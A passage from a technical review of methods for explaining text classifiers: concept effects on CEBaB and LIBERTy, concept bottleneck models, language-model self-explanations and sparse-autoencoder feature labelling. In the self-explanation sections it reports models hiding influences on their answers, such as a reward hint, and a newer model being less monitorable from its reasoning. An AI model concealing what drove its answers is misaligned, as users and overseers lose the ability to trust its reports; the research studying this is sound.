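Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But BERT reacts to service about 45% more strongly than people do. Someone whose review complained about a waiter might want to know that, and a list of highlighted words could not show it.

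The edits sometimes change more than the intended concept. Crowdworkers turned one review into both "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first version was supposed to criticise the ambience and the second to express no opinion about it, and most labellers agreed that they did. The first got one star and the second got five, and the dataset treats this difference as an effect of ambience, although the two versions give opposite verdicts on the whole visit. In another pair, "this is a HOTEL restaurant" became "this is an extremely loud restaurant", so the complaint about noise replaced a remark about the hotel. When two people edited the same review with the same goal, the ratings of their versions differed by at most one star in most cases. That is acceptable for averages, but one star is more than the average effect of restaurant noise on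 the rating.

### How concept methods did on CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to test explanation methods. Each method had to predict how changing an aspect of a review would change the model's output, without seeing the edited text. Their baseline was an approximate counterfactual. To estimate the effect of bad food, it picks another real review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambience and noise, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews.

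The table shows the errors for a version of BERT that predicts one to five stars, so lower is better. The direction column gives the cosine distance between the predicted and actual changes in the five probabilities. The size column compares only how large the two changes are, and the last column combines direction and size.

| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
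| Approximate counterfactual | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts BERT's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label. CONEXP compares average outputs for reviews with and without a property, which is the confounded comparison from the example above. INLP removes from the activations any information a linear classifier could use to recognise the concept. CausaLM trains a second model that is meant to lack the concept.

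None of these methods clearly beat the baseline, and Abraham and colleagues call the results "starkly negative". S-Learner had a smaller combined error, and INLP was about as good on direction, but the baseline was best on size. TCAV did no better than random predictions on direction, and ConceptSHAP did worse.

The comparison put TCAV and ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage, however. The baseline and S-Learner were given the change the editor had made and used classifiers trained to recognise all four aspects. TCAV and ConceptSHAP were given neither the change nor the other labels. Abraham and colleagues also had to adapt both methods, because TCAV normally gives one score for a whole class and ConceptSHAP divides accuracy among concepts. Their TCAV direction for food separated reviews that mentioned the quality of the food from reviews that didn't, so TCAV predicted the same effect for a given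 review whether the food got better or worse, although the true effects are opposite. If half the changes go each way, any such method will have an average direction error close to 1.00. Abraham and colleagues say the poor results need further analysis, but this is probably one of the reasons for them.

Still, in every model tested, the four aspects had a completeness above 0.9, but ConceptSHAP estimated their effects badly. High completeness means that a set of concepts is sufficient for a prediction, but we can't tell from it what would happen if one of them changed.

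CEBaB is also a fairly easy test. The reviews are short, there are only four concepts, and reviewers usually state their opinions about food and service directly. Methods that do poorly on it are unlikely to do better on a medical record or a contract.

### Counterfactuals from language models

A language model can write the missing review, so the explanation can use the causal definition directly. According to *LIBERTy*, Gat and colleagues showed in 2023 that this worked better on CEBaB than matching methods. Like the baseline, matching methods look for a similar real text that already has the desired property.

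*LIBERTy* found the opposite. Its three datasets contain medical forum posts, personal statements by job applicants, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work. The texts average more than 300 words, and each dataset has at least eight concepts. The researchers wrote down how the concepts influence one another, then drew values for them at random and had GPT-4o write a text to match. To make a counterfactual, they changed one value, recalculated every value that depended on it, and had GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same narrative template and fictional author.

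This requires deciding what else may change along with the concept, a decision CEBaB avoided by asking editors to keep everything else constant. In the job applications, gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence the applicant's quality. A counterfactual for gender therefore also changes the applicant's education and experience where they depend on gender. That is appropriate for measuring how gender affects applicants overall, but testing whether a model discriminates between equally qualified men and women would require holding education and experience constant. Both are reasonable meanings of "the effect of gender."

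*LIBERTy* measures the distance between the estimated and actual effects, and how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on the probability of a class. Guessing would be right about half the time on the second measure. The results are averages over three datasets and five models.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Correct order (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
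| Matching with a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approximate counterfactual, as in CEBaB | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The best method searches for similar texts using the activations of a model trained to predict the same label. It explained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, very well, with an error of 0.16, but its error for GPT-4o was 0.48. The model used for matching is probably much more similar to DeBERTa than to GPT-4o.

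The paper attributes the reversal to how the reference texts were made. People wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals by editing reviews, and language models are good at imitating such edits. In *LIBERTy*, the right answer follows from the rules that generated the data, and matching benefits because the texts it uses come from the same process. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that each benchmark favours the method most similar to the way its own answers were made. *LIBERTy* calls its reference answers "silver" rather than gold because its texts are artificial. It remains unclear which result is the better guide for real applications, where nobody knows the rules behind the text.

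Explanations of whole models were also unreliable. Among nurses, the three concepts with the largest effects on one model were gender, department and age. ConceptSHAP, combined with TCAV, ranked gender, race and seniority as the top three. The best matching method correctly identified gender and age, but it too included seniority and missed department.

Concept effects can still show things that word scores can't. *LIBERTy* reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which had no training on these tasks, reacted less to demographic concepts than models trained on the data, and suggests that their developers had trained them not to. For job applications, the effect of race was 0.417 for GPT-4o and 0.715 for DeBERTa. But in the nurse interviews, race had a larger effect on GPT-4o than on any of the other four models, so its low sensitivity to race in one task did not predict its sensitivity in the other.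 GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are older models, and the figures may not apply to current ones.

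## Text classifiers that decide through named concepts

Methods that look for concepts in a finished model have to work out afterwards which ones it used. The alternative is to build a classifier that can only use concepts from a list. Koh and colleagues proposed this design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020, originally for images. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe it as two functions. One turns the input x into concept scores c, and the other turns those scores into the output y:

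c = f(x), y = g(c)

The function g never receives the text itself. It is often just a weighted sum, which a person can read.

Suppose a classifier for restaurant reviews uses three concepts, food, service and noise, and scores each +1 for praise, −1 for a complaint and 0 if the review doesn't mention it. A diner writes, "Wonderful lamb, and our waiter could not have been kinder, but we had to shout to hear each other." The scoring step correctly gives food +1 and noise −1, but it wrongly gives service −1 because of the words "could not". The weights are 1.2 for food, 0.8 for service and 0.2 for noise.

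| | Food | Service | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | +1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Score × weight | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| After correcting service to +1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

A total above zero means "positive", so the classifier classifies the review correctly, but by a small margin. With the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^−total), its total of 0.2 becomes a probability of 0.55. If a person corrects the service score, the total rises to 1.8 and the probability to 0.86. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. Highlighted words don't allow this kind of correction, because a reader who sees "not" in red has no way to tell the classifier what the word meant.

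The correction applies only to this review. The classifier will probably also misread the next review that says a waiter "could not have been kinder", unless someone retrains it or adds a memory for past corrections, as one method in Sinha and Zhang's survey does.

The products in the table are also faithful in a way that word scores are not. They are the calculation itself, so explaining the output doesn't require deleting words or dividing credit between words. But they explain only the step from concepts to output, not why service got −1.

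Developers can train both steps together by minimizing

(error in the label) + λ · (error in the concept scores)

where λ sets how much the concept scores matter. With a small λ, the scores can drift away from their names if that improves the prediction. Another option is to train g separately, on the correct concept values.

### Concepts that people label in advance

Training f in this way requires texts that people have labelled for every concept, and few such texts exist. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, note that a list of m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m. They reviewed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020 and listed the ten datasets used most often. Nine contain images and one contains text: CEBaB, the set of edited restaurant reviews. Four of the papers used CEBaB, while 72 used a collection of bird photographs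 with 312 labelled concepts.

For reviews, accuracy is less of a problem than the need for concept labels. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, compared a bottleneck built on RoBERTa with plain RoBERTa on three sets of reviews that have concept labels. The bottleneck scored 66.9% on CEBaB, compared with 68.2% for plain RoBERTa. The scores were 88.3% and 88.2% on beer reviews, and 97.9% and 98.1% on hotel reviews.

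### Concepts that a language model proposes or scores

A language model can replace the annotators. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) describes several classifiers of this kind. Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 both to find the concepts, without human labels, and to measure them in each text. Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models get their concepts from ChatGPT but score them with an embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts and concept names that match. This should match "the waiter rolled his eyes" with "rude service", but it may also match "the waiter was never rude" with "rude service", since sentences about the same subject tend to have similar vectors.

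Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues' own model recognises hate speech and counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate. Here people choose the concepts and a language model scores them. The concepts are adjectives that the researchers collected from the literature and extended with the help of social scientists. For each post and each adjective, the software asks Llama, an openly available language model, whether the adjective describes the post. It doesn't use the written answer, which can change when someone repeats the question. It adds up the probabilities that the answer begins with some form of "yes":

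c_j = Σ P(v | question about adjective j and the post), for v = "Yes", "yes", "YES", …

This gives the same score every time. A small network with about 76,000 trainable parameters then predicts the label from the scores. A gate in the network learns how relevant each adjective is, and one version adds a penalty for relying on the same adjective for several classes.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tested the model on five datasets and scored it with macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. The model averaged 0.685, compared with 0.713 for XLM-RoBERTa-large, a conventional language model they trained on the same tasks. Llama averaged only 0.42 when asked directly for the label, but it was given no training examples.

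The adjectives are more informative for some tasks than for others. In 100 offensive German posts, the highest-scoring adjectives included "pejorative", "derogatory", "degrading" and "defamatory". These have the same weakness as the film-review concept "the worst movie" when used to explain why a post was classified as offensive.

### Excerpts as concepts

Some models learn their concepts from the labels of the main task alone. ConRAT, which Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, developed for reviews, represents each concept by a run of consecutive words. One part of the model picks an excerpt of fixed length for each concept, and another decides whether the concept is really present. A third part reads only the excerpts, gives each one its own class scores P_k, and adds them up:

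class scores = Σ_k α_k s_k P_k

The presence score s_k is 1 or 0, and α_k is the concept's weight. In Antognini and Faltings' example, the model selects five excerpts from a beer review, each about a different aspect of the beer, although its training used only the overall rating.

Without further rules, all the excerpts might come from the same enthusiastic sentence. ConRAT therefore has a penalty for shared words. If M is a table with one row per concept, containing a 1 for each word in the excerpt and a 0 for every other word, the penalty is

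‖M Mᵀ − ℓI‖²

where ℓ is the length of an excerpt and I is the identity matrix. The entries of M Mᵀ count how many words each pair of excerpts has in common, so two excerpts that share three words add 3² + 3² = 18. Since excerpts can be separate and still say the same thing, another penalty applies when their internal representations are similar.

The fixed excerpt length is crude. Antognini and Faltings note that ten 20-word excerpts would use up a 200-word review. If a review mentions the waiter in its first and last sentences, one short excerpt also can't cover both mentions. Antognini and Faltings write that nothing prevents ConRAT from picking up accidental patterns in the data. Its concepts, like COCKATIEL's, have no names until a person supplies them.

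### A language model as test reader

Sun and colleagues designed ECO-Concept to deal with concepts that make no sense to people. It has 20 slots, each of which can represent one concept. RoBERTa first turns the text into one vector per token. ECO-Concept then divides each token's weight among the slots, whereas ordinary attention would divide each slot's weight among the tokens. If one slot gets 0.9 of the weight for "waiter", only 0.1 is left for the other 19. A slot's concept score is the sum of its weights across the whole text, and a weighted sum of the 20 scores gives the prediction. Two extra terms in training encourage each slot to respond to similar content in different texts and to differ from the other slots.

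This produces concepts that help with the task, but some remain vague. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second round of training, in which language models stand in for human readers:

1. GPT-4o receives the ten texts in which a slot was most active, along with the slot's weights, and summarises what the slot responds to.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the summary and other texts, and marks the tokens that fit it on a scale from 0 to 1.
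3. The training compares these marks with the slot's own weights and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

For one text, the mismatch is the sum of the squared differences between the slot's weights and the marks. Suppose the summary is "poor service", and GPT-4o-mini marks the four words of "The waiter ignored us" as 0, 1, 1 and 0. A slot with weights of 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 has a mismatch of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. A slot with weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has a mismatch of 3.07, so training pushes it towards "waiter" and "ignored". The loss averages the mismatch over texts and multiplies it by the concept's importance, because it matters more that people understand the most influential concepts. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a slot, the method sets all the marks to zero, which pushes the slot to respond less. The procedure repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took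 at most three rounds.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on seven datasets.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | ECO-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurants) | 64.0 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Beer reviews | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Hotel reviews | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| IMDB (films) | 91.2 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| AGnews (news articles) | 93.4 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Twitter | 77.5 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| SciCite (citations in papers) | 84.5 | 85.8 | 86.0 |

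RoBERTa is the fair comparison, because ECO-Concept is built on it. The two models tie on four datasets, and ECO-Concept is ahead by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on the other three. The smaller leads may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the bottleneck lowers accuracy. This undermines the common assumption that a text classifier has to lose accuracy to become readable, at least for models of this size and tasks with a few classes.

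The concepts are less convincing. Depending on the dataset, 60% to 85% of ECO-Concept's 20 concepts had a clear meaning. The other three to eight can still affect the prediction. ECO-Concept had the highest share of clear concepts on six of the seven datasets, but on Twitter it reached 60% while the best competing method reached 80%. Language models helped both to train the concepts and to judge the results, which may make the method look better than it is, although Sun and colleagues also ran tests with people.

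### Scores that carry more than their names

The best-known objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, where a concept's score contains information that its name doesn't convey. Suppose price affects the ratings in the restaurant example but isn't on the list of concepts. During training, the model might learn to give noise a score of −0.6 for loud restaurants with fair prices and −0.9 for loud restaurants that overcharge. This improves the prediction, but someone reading the explanation would attribute the whole effect to noise when part of it comes from price.

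Sinha and Zhang describe related failures in image models. In one study, a model still predicted a concept after researchers covered the part of the picture that showed it. A text classifier could similarly predict rude service from an angry tone, even after the sentence about the waiter is removed.

Skirzyński and colleagues studied leakage with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They drew thousands of cartoon robots and assigned each to one of two types based on features such as the shape of its head and feet. They then trained bottlenecks with different concept lists and corrected the concept scores with the true values. A neural network without a bottleneck was right about 88% of the time.

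| Concept list | Accuracy before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts that determine the type | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts visible in the training sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same sample concepts, labelled by software | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Replacing wrong concept scores with right ones helped a great deal with accurate concept labels, but made the model worse with automatic ones. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" the scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding never switched a concept between present and absent, so a model that used only the named concepts would have lost nothing. But with the list from the language model, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 7.8 points, the same drop as with the true values. The model had relied on fine differences in the scores, which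 rounding removed.

Some of the loss may come from the procedure. For the automatic lists, it replaces scores with unusually high or low ones, and several extreme scores together may be as unfamiliar to the model as a review with half its words missing. Even so, a model that performs worse when someone enters the right answers isn't much use to a person who wants to correct it.

The pattern also appeared with real photographs of 25 bird species, though in a single run. Before any corrections, a bottleneck with automatically labelled concepts looked far better than one with human labels, with 84.8% accuracy against 39.6%. After every concept was corrected, accuracy fell to 44.5% with the automatic labels and rose to 70.6% with the human ones.

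These experiments used images, but text bottlenecks also have graded scores. The probability that Llama outputs "yes" for "sarcastic" can be 0.58 for one post and 0.62 for another, and the network that receives these scores can use the difference. Rounding the scores and measuring how much accuracy drops would be an easy way to test any such classifier for this.

One remedy is to pass the extra information through a separate path, such as additional unnamed concepts or a direct connection from the input to the output, so that the model relies less on the named scores to carry it. Sinha and Zhang report that this can reduce leakage, but the named concepts no longer explain the whole prediction. None of the ten designs they compare has all six properties they look for, which include resistance to leakage and to small changes in the input.

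### What the list leaves out

A list can also lack a concept the task requires. In the robot experiment, a robot's type depends on whether its feet are pointed or flat. The list instead contains the six specific foot shapes found in the training sample, but the test robots have ten different shapes among them. About 40% of the test robots have feet that don't match any shape on the list. Because a missing concept has no score to correct, the model was right on only 77% of these robots even after every listed concept was corrected, compared with 92% of the rest.

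The obvious reply is to let the model use other information too. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that do this. None of them beat the ordinary network, even with perfect corrections, and because the data were artificial, the reasons could be traced:

- Concept Embedding Models did store the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that the prediction step had not learned to use.
- Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models represent "present" and "absent" by two vectors. For a concept they couldn't detect, the two were nearly identical, so a correction changed almost nothing.
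- Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models became worse at the task by learning the incomplete list. Without the concepts, they were eight points more accurate.

The gap in the concept list was a fault in the data, but the three designs each failed to compensate for it in a different way. On an ordinary dataset, where nobody knows which concepts are missing, all three would simply have looked inaccurate.

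The hate-speech model may show the same problem in text. One of its five tasks is to sort counter-speech into seven types, including facts, questions and humour. On this task, the adjectives alone scored 0.630, compared with 0.746 for XLM-RoBERTa-large. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues combined the adjectives with a conventional model's representation of the text, the score rose by 8.4 points to 0.714. They conclude from the average over all five tasks that the text adds little to the adjectives. That is true of the average, but not of this task. Presumably adjectives describe the tone of a reply better than they show whether it asks a question or cites a fact.

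ECO-Concept learns its concepts from the data instead of using a fixed list, but the number of concepts must still be set in advance. Sun and colleagues know of no good way to adjust that number during training.

Written descriptions can also omit details that a picture would usually show, such as a robot's feet. Skirzyński and colleagues' software can produce such descriptions of the robots, including some that say only "it has feet" and some that don't mention feet at all. Their reported experiments don't use these texts, which would be a good test of whether a bottleneck can distinguish "not mentioned" from "no".

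### An opaque step in a new place

Sun and colleagues object that Text Bottleneck Models rely on a language model, itself a black box, to map each text to the concepts. The weighted sum at the end is easy to read, but the mapping is the harder step. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues accept that their own model has the same limitation and say that it doesn't make language models transparent.

The choice of language model affects the results. With the same adjectives, the hate-speech model averaged 0.655 when Llama 2 did the scoring and 0.685 when Llama 3.1 did. So the name "sarcastic" doesn't fully define the concept, because its score also depends on how a particular version of Llama interprets the word.

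Moving the opaque step still helps, because a moderator can read a post and judge whether "sarcastic" fits without knowing how Llama scored it. A bare verdict of "hate speech" is harder to check, because the moderator has to guess which of many considerations led to it. A bottleneck breaks one difficult question into several easier ones, but it doesn't show which words led to each answer.

The same objection applies to ECO-Concept, even though it shows words. As with attention weights in BERT, a slot's weight on "kinder" may partly reflect the words before it, "could not have been". ConRAT gives a stronger guarantee because its prediction step uses only the excerpts. However, like the two-stage models in ERASER, it may select excerpts to fit a label it has already determined.

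The finished explanations are also hard to judge, even for images. In Karadag, Oklan and colleagues' (2026) *CBX-Bench*, people compared explanations from image bottlenecks 900 times, and all three annotators agreed in only 31.4% of cases.

### When corrections are worth the effort

Intervention is the strongest practical argument for a bottleneck, but its value depends on who makes the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each right about 80% of the time. With accurately labelled concepts, the expert achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model only 11%. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, but the language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept the classifier most often got wrong. When the researchers swapped only their answers about knees, the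 results swapped too. If one language model scores the concepts in a text and another checks them, both may fail on sarcasm, and the check would then add little where it is most needed.

A rule that looks sensible can also remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues prevented knees from counting against one type of robot, as a developer might if they thought the feature was irrelevant. Accuracy before correction went up, because the classifier no longer used a concept it couldn't detect, but correcting every concept then added only one or two points instead of about eight.

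Bottlenecks did best on a task that resembles a checklist. The classifier had to decide whether a completed Sudoku was valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It could pass uncertain cases to a person, as long as it was right on 99% of the ones it kept. The standard bottleneck kept about 80% of the boards, compared with less than 3% for an ordinary network. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a similar advantage in checking documents, where many conditions must also all hold.

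Small errors also add up in such tasks. With clear images, the bottleneck judged 97.5% of the individual rows, columns and blocks correctly, but made at least one mistake on a quarter of the boards. With blurred images, its accuracy on individual concepts fell to 92.3%, and the share of boards with a mistake rose to 59%. Similarly, a classifier that checks contracts for 27 required clauses could be highly accurate on each clause and still make an error on many contracts.

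## Explanations written by language models

When asked why it judged a restaurant review to be negative, a chatbot can answer in plain sentences, perhaps that the waiter ignored the diner. The answer can include a concept that no single word in the review expresses. Language models can also describe parts of other models, based on the texts that activate those parts. Both uses produce readable explanations, which Bodria and colleagues considered hard to find for text, but it is difficult to know whether these explanations are true.

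### When a model explains its own answer

A language model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text, one token at a time. In simplified form, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the process with two functions:

y = b(x), e = g(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and e is the explanation. Both the answer and the explanation also depend on hidden influences, such as tendencies the model acquired in training. Because the model can base its explanation on the prompt and the answer alone, the explanation can fit both even if something else led to the answer. Models have also learned from a lot of text in which people justify their opinions, so they are good at giving the reason a sensible person would give. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, the explanation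 also depends heavily on how the user words the request.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a better candidate for an explanation, because the model reads it while producing the answer. To test whether the answer depends on the written steps, Lanham and colleagues (2023) removed parts of the reasoning or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake, the model probably didn't need that step. Cheah and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models don't reliably use their written reasoning.

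A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still be incomplete. If a user hints that the answer is B, the model may write steps that lead to B without mentioning the hint. The answer would depend on those steps, but a reader wouldn't learn why the model wrote them.

### Adding a word and checking the explanation

The basic way to test whether a model's explanation omits an influence on its answer is to change something that sways the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023 and found that models gave convincing justifications for answers that hidden biases had influenced.

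In an example from Cheah and colleagues, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model then chooses "to take credit", the word must have caused the change, since nothing else in the prompt is different. A faithful explanation should mention that word, not just describe how colleagues behave at work.

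Inserting a word avoids much of the trouble with deleting words, because the prompt remains a complete text. Cheah and colleagues also had a language model choose the most natural of several possible insertions.

A model could pass a simple version of this test by mentioning every word in the prompt. The tests used by Atanasova and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 would not detect a model that did this, because they counted only the cases in which the inserted word changed the answer. Cheah and colleagues also count the cases in which it didn't. They measure the correlation between whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

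| | Mentions when the answer changed | Mentions when it didn't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 41 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 0 |
| Model B | 41 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 0.66 |

For Model B, the calculation is

(41 × 42 − 9 × 8) / √(50 × 50 × 49 × 51) = 0.66

where 42 and 9 are the numbers of explanations in each group that didn't mention the word, and the numbers under the root are the totals for each row and column of the counts. Both models mention 82% of the words that mattered, but only Model B's explanations help a reader tell which words those were.

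Cheah and colleagues tested eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Before any special training, the correlation was near zero. They then rewarded the models for mentioning an inserted word or phrase only when it had changed the answer, which raised the correlation to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of questions used in training and 0.691 on other kinds.

In a separate experiment, the models were trained to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The correlation between their predictions and the actual effects rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the same influences when asked to explain their answers. Identifying a cause when asked about it directly is apparently a different skill from including it in an explanation.

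The improvement may be narrow. After learning to disclose random inserted words, Llama also became somewhat better at disclosing hints about the user's opinion, but Qwen didn't. Training on hints didn't help either model disclose random words. The reward also requires only a mention, so an explanation could include the word "secretly" and still give a false reason for the answer. Cheah and colleagues looked for shortcuts such as copying large parts of the prompt and concluded that the models weren't using them. Even if a model disclosed every inserted word, we still wouldn't know why it had first answered "to be helpful".

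Larger models can also fail to mention a decisive influence on their answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that offered a reward for even ones. The model always gave an odd number without this prompt, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers call the behaviour brittle, so it is weak evidence about how often such omissions happen. The model also hadn't been asked to explain itself, but a user who saw only the even number would have had no clue why it was wrong.

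*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a form of self-explanation that is easier to check. The model rewrites a text so that its own prediction would change, and the researcher then gives it the new text to see whether the prediction changes. For example, the model might rewrite a negative restaurant review so that the waiter is friendly, and the researcher can test whether it classifies the new version as positive. This check requires no access to the model's internals, but as with other counterfactuals, something other than the waiter's friendliness may have caused the change.

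Better models won't necessarily write more revealing reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to detect what the model is doing from its written reasoning. OpenAI is concerned with supervising models rather than explaining answers to users, but both require the reasoning to include what matters.

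### Breaking activations into features

Researchers can examine a model's activations instead of relying on its own account. The neuron, which produces a single activation, is the obvious unit to describe, but one neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as French recipes, football scores and legal disclaimers. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

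A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these combinations. It is a small network that rewrites the activations as a list of features, most of which are zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the method to detecting machine-written text, gives the standard equations. If a is the list of activations, then

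f = σ(W₁a + c₁)

â = W₂f + c₂

The first line calculates the feature strengths f. The function σ is often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line produces the reconstruction â. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training adjusts the W's and c's to minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ · (|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its size. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

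Suppose a model has only two activations, which are (3, 4) for one restaurant review. The autoencoder's dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), for complaints, and (0, 1), for restaurants. The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly by using these features with strengths of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A third feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) could rebuild them by itself with a strength of 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the penalty would be only 5λ. Training therefore favours the third feature, which a person would probably label "complaints about restaurants".

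A dictionary can contain far more features than the model has activations at that point in the model. In 2024, the Llama Scope project extracted millions of features from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't require anyone to choose the concepts in advance, but the features come without names, and people can't label millions of them by hand.

### Labelling a feature and scoring the label

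Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed the usual solution in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Researchers now use the same procedure for features:

1. They run many texts through the model and collect passages in which the feature is strongly active.
2. They show these passages to a language model and ask what they have in common. The answer becomes the label.
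3. They give another language model the label and some text, and ask it to predict the feature's activation for each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the passages with the strongest activations are all about waiters who ignored their customers, so the label is "inattentive waiters". The researchers score the label on one sentence about such a waiter and one about something else. The numbers below are invented.

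| Token | Actual activation | Predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| waiter | 4 | 8 |
| ignored | 8 | 6 |
| us | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | 3 | 0 |
| answered | 5 | 0 |
| my | 0 | 0 |
| letter | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.80 on the first sentence but only 0.65 on both together, because the feature also responds to an unanswered letter. A label such as "people being ignored" would have predicted this response, but the passages used to write the actual label gave no reason to choose it.

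Real scores are usually much lower. Only about 1,000 of the neurons that Bills and colleagues labelled, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Scores were low partly because neurons tend to have several meanings, but a low score may also mean that the second language model predicted badly from a good label. A high score can partly reflect the second model's ability to guess patterns rather than the quality of the label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automatic scores to choices in setting up the procedure, so scores from different projects may not be comparable.

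Some researchers use simpler questions, such as whether a whole text will activate the feature. Others check whether a label is specific enough and whether it covers everything the feature responds to. These tests concern only the texts that activate a feature. To test its effect on the output, researchers turn the feature up and see whether the output changes as the label suggests. If turning up "people being ignored" makes a model write about loneliness, the label is at least roughly right. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* describes such tests as the most rigorous, but most automatic metrics still measure only correlations.

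### Why a good label can mislead

Sparse autoencoders reduce the problem of features having several meanings but don't remove it. A feature may still respond to both unanswered letters and late trains, and a single label for it will then be either incomplete or too broad to be informative. Language models often write the broad label. PRISM, a method from 2025, therefore allows several descriptions for one feature.

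A label based only on a feature's strongest activations can also be misleading. For example, a feature may respond strongly to inattentive waiters and weakly to anything involving a restaurant. A label that mentions only inattentive waiters would be clear but wrong most of the time the feature is active. Scoring labels on weaker activations helps to reveal this, but someone who reads only the feature's ten strongest examples will probably find the label convincing.

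A larger dictionary creates a different problem. A feature for complaints about restaurants may split into one for food and one for service. This is useful if the reader wants more detail, but *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures of automatic labelling, points out that some splits don't produce meaningful smaller concepts. A general feature can also acquire arbitrary exceptions, which researchers call feature absorption. In the example with two activations, the general complaint feature stayed inactive on a review that was a complaint because the dictionary already had a feature for restaurant complaints. Someone who used the general feature to find all complaints would miss the ones about restaurants.

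Looking at features one at a time won't reveal the complaints that the complaint feature misses, because every text that activates it is a complaint. Researchers have to start with known complaints and look for those that don't activate it, which again requires labelled texts.

A larger dictionary of features isn't always easier to understand. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on image models, using pairs of artificial pictures that differed in exactly one property. Making the dictionary larger could weaken the match between features and properties, and moderate sizes worked best. The result may not apply to language models, but the method would be worth copying for them. CEBaB's edited reviews come close to being pairs of texts that differ in one property.

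### Simple methods did as well or better

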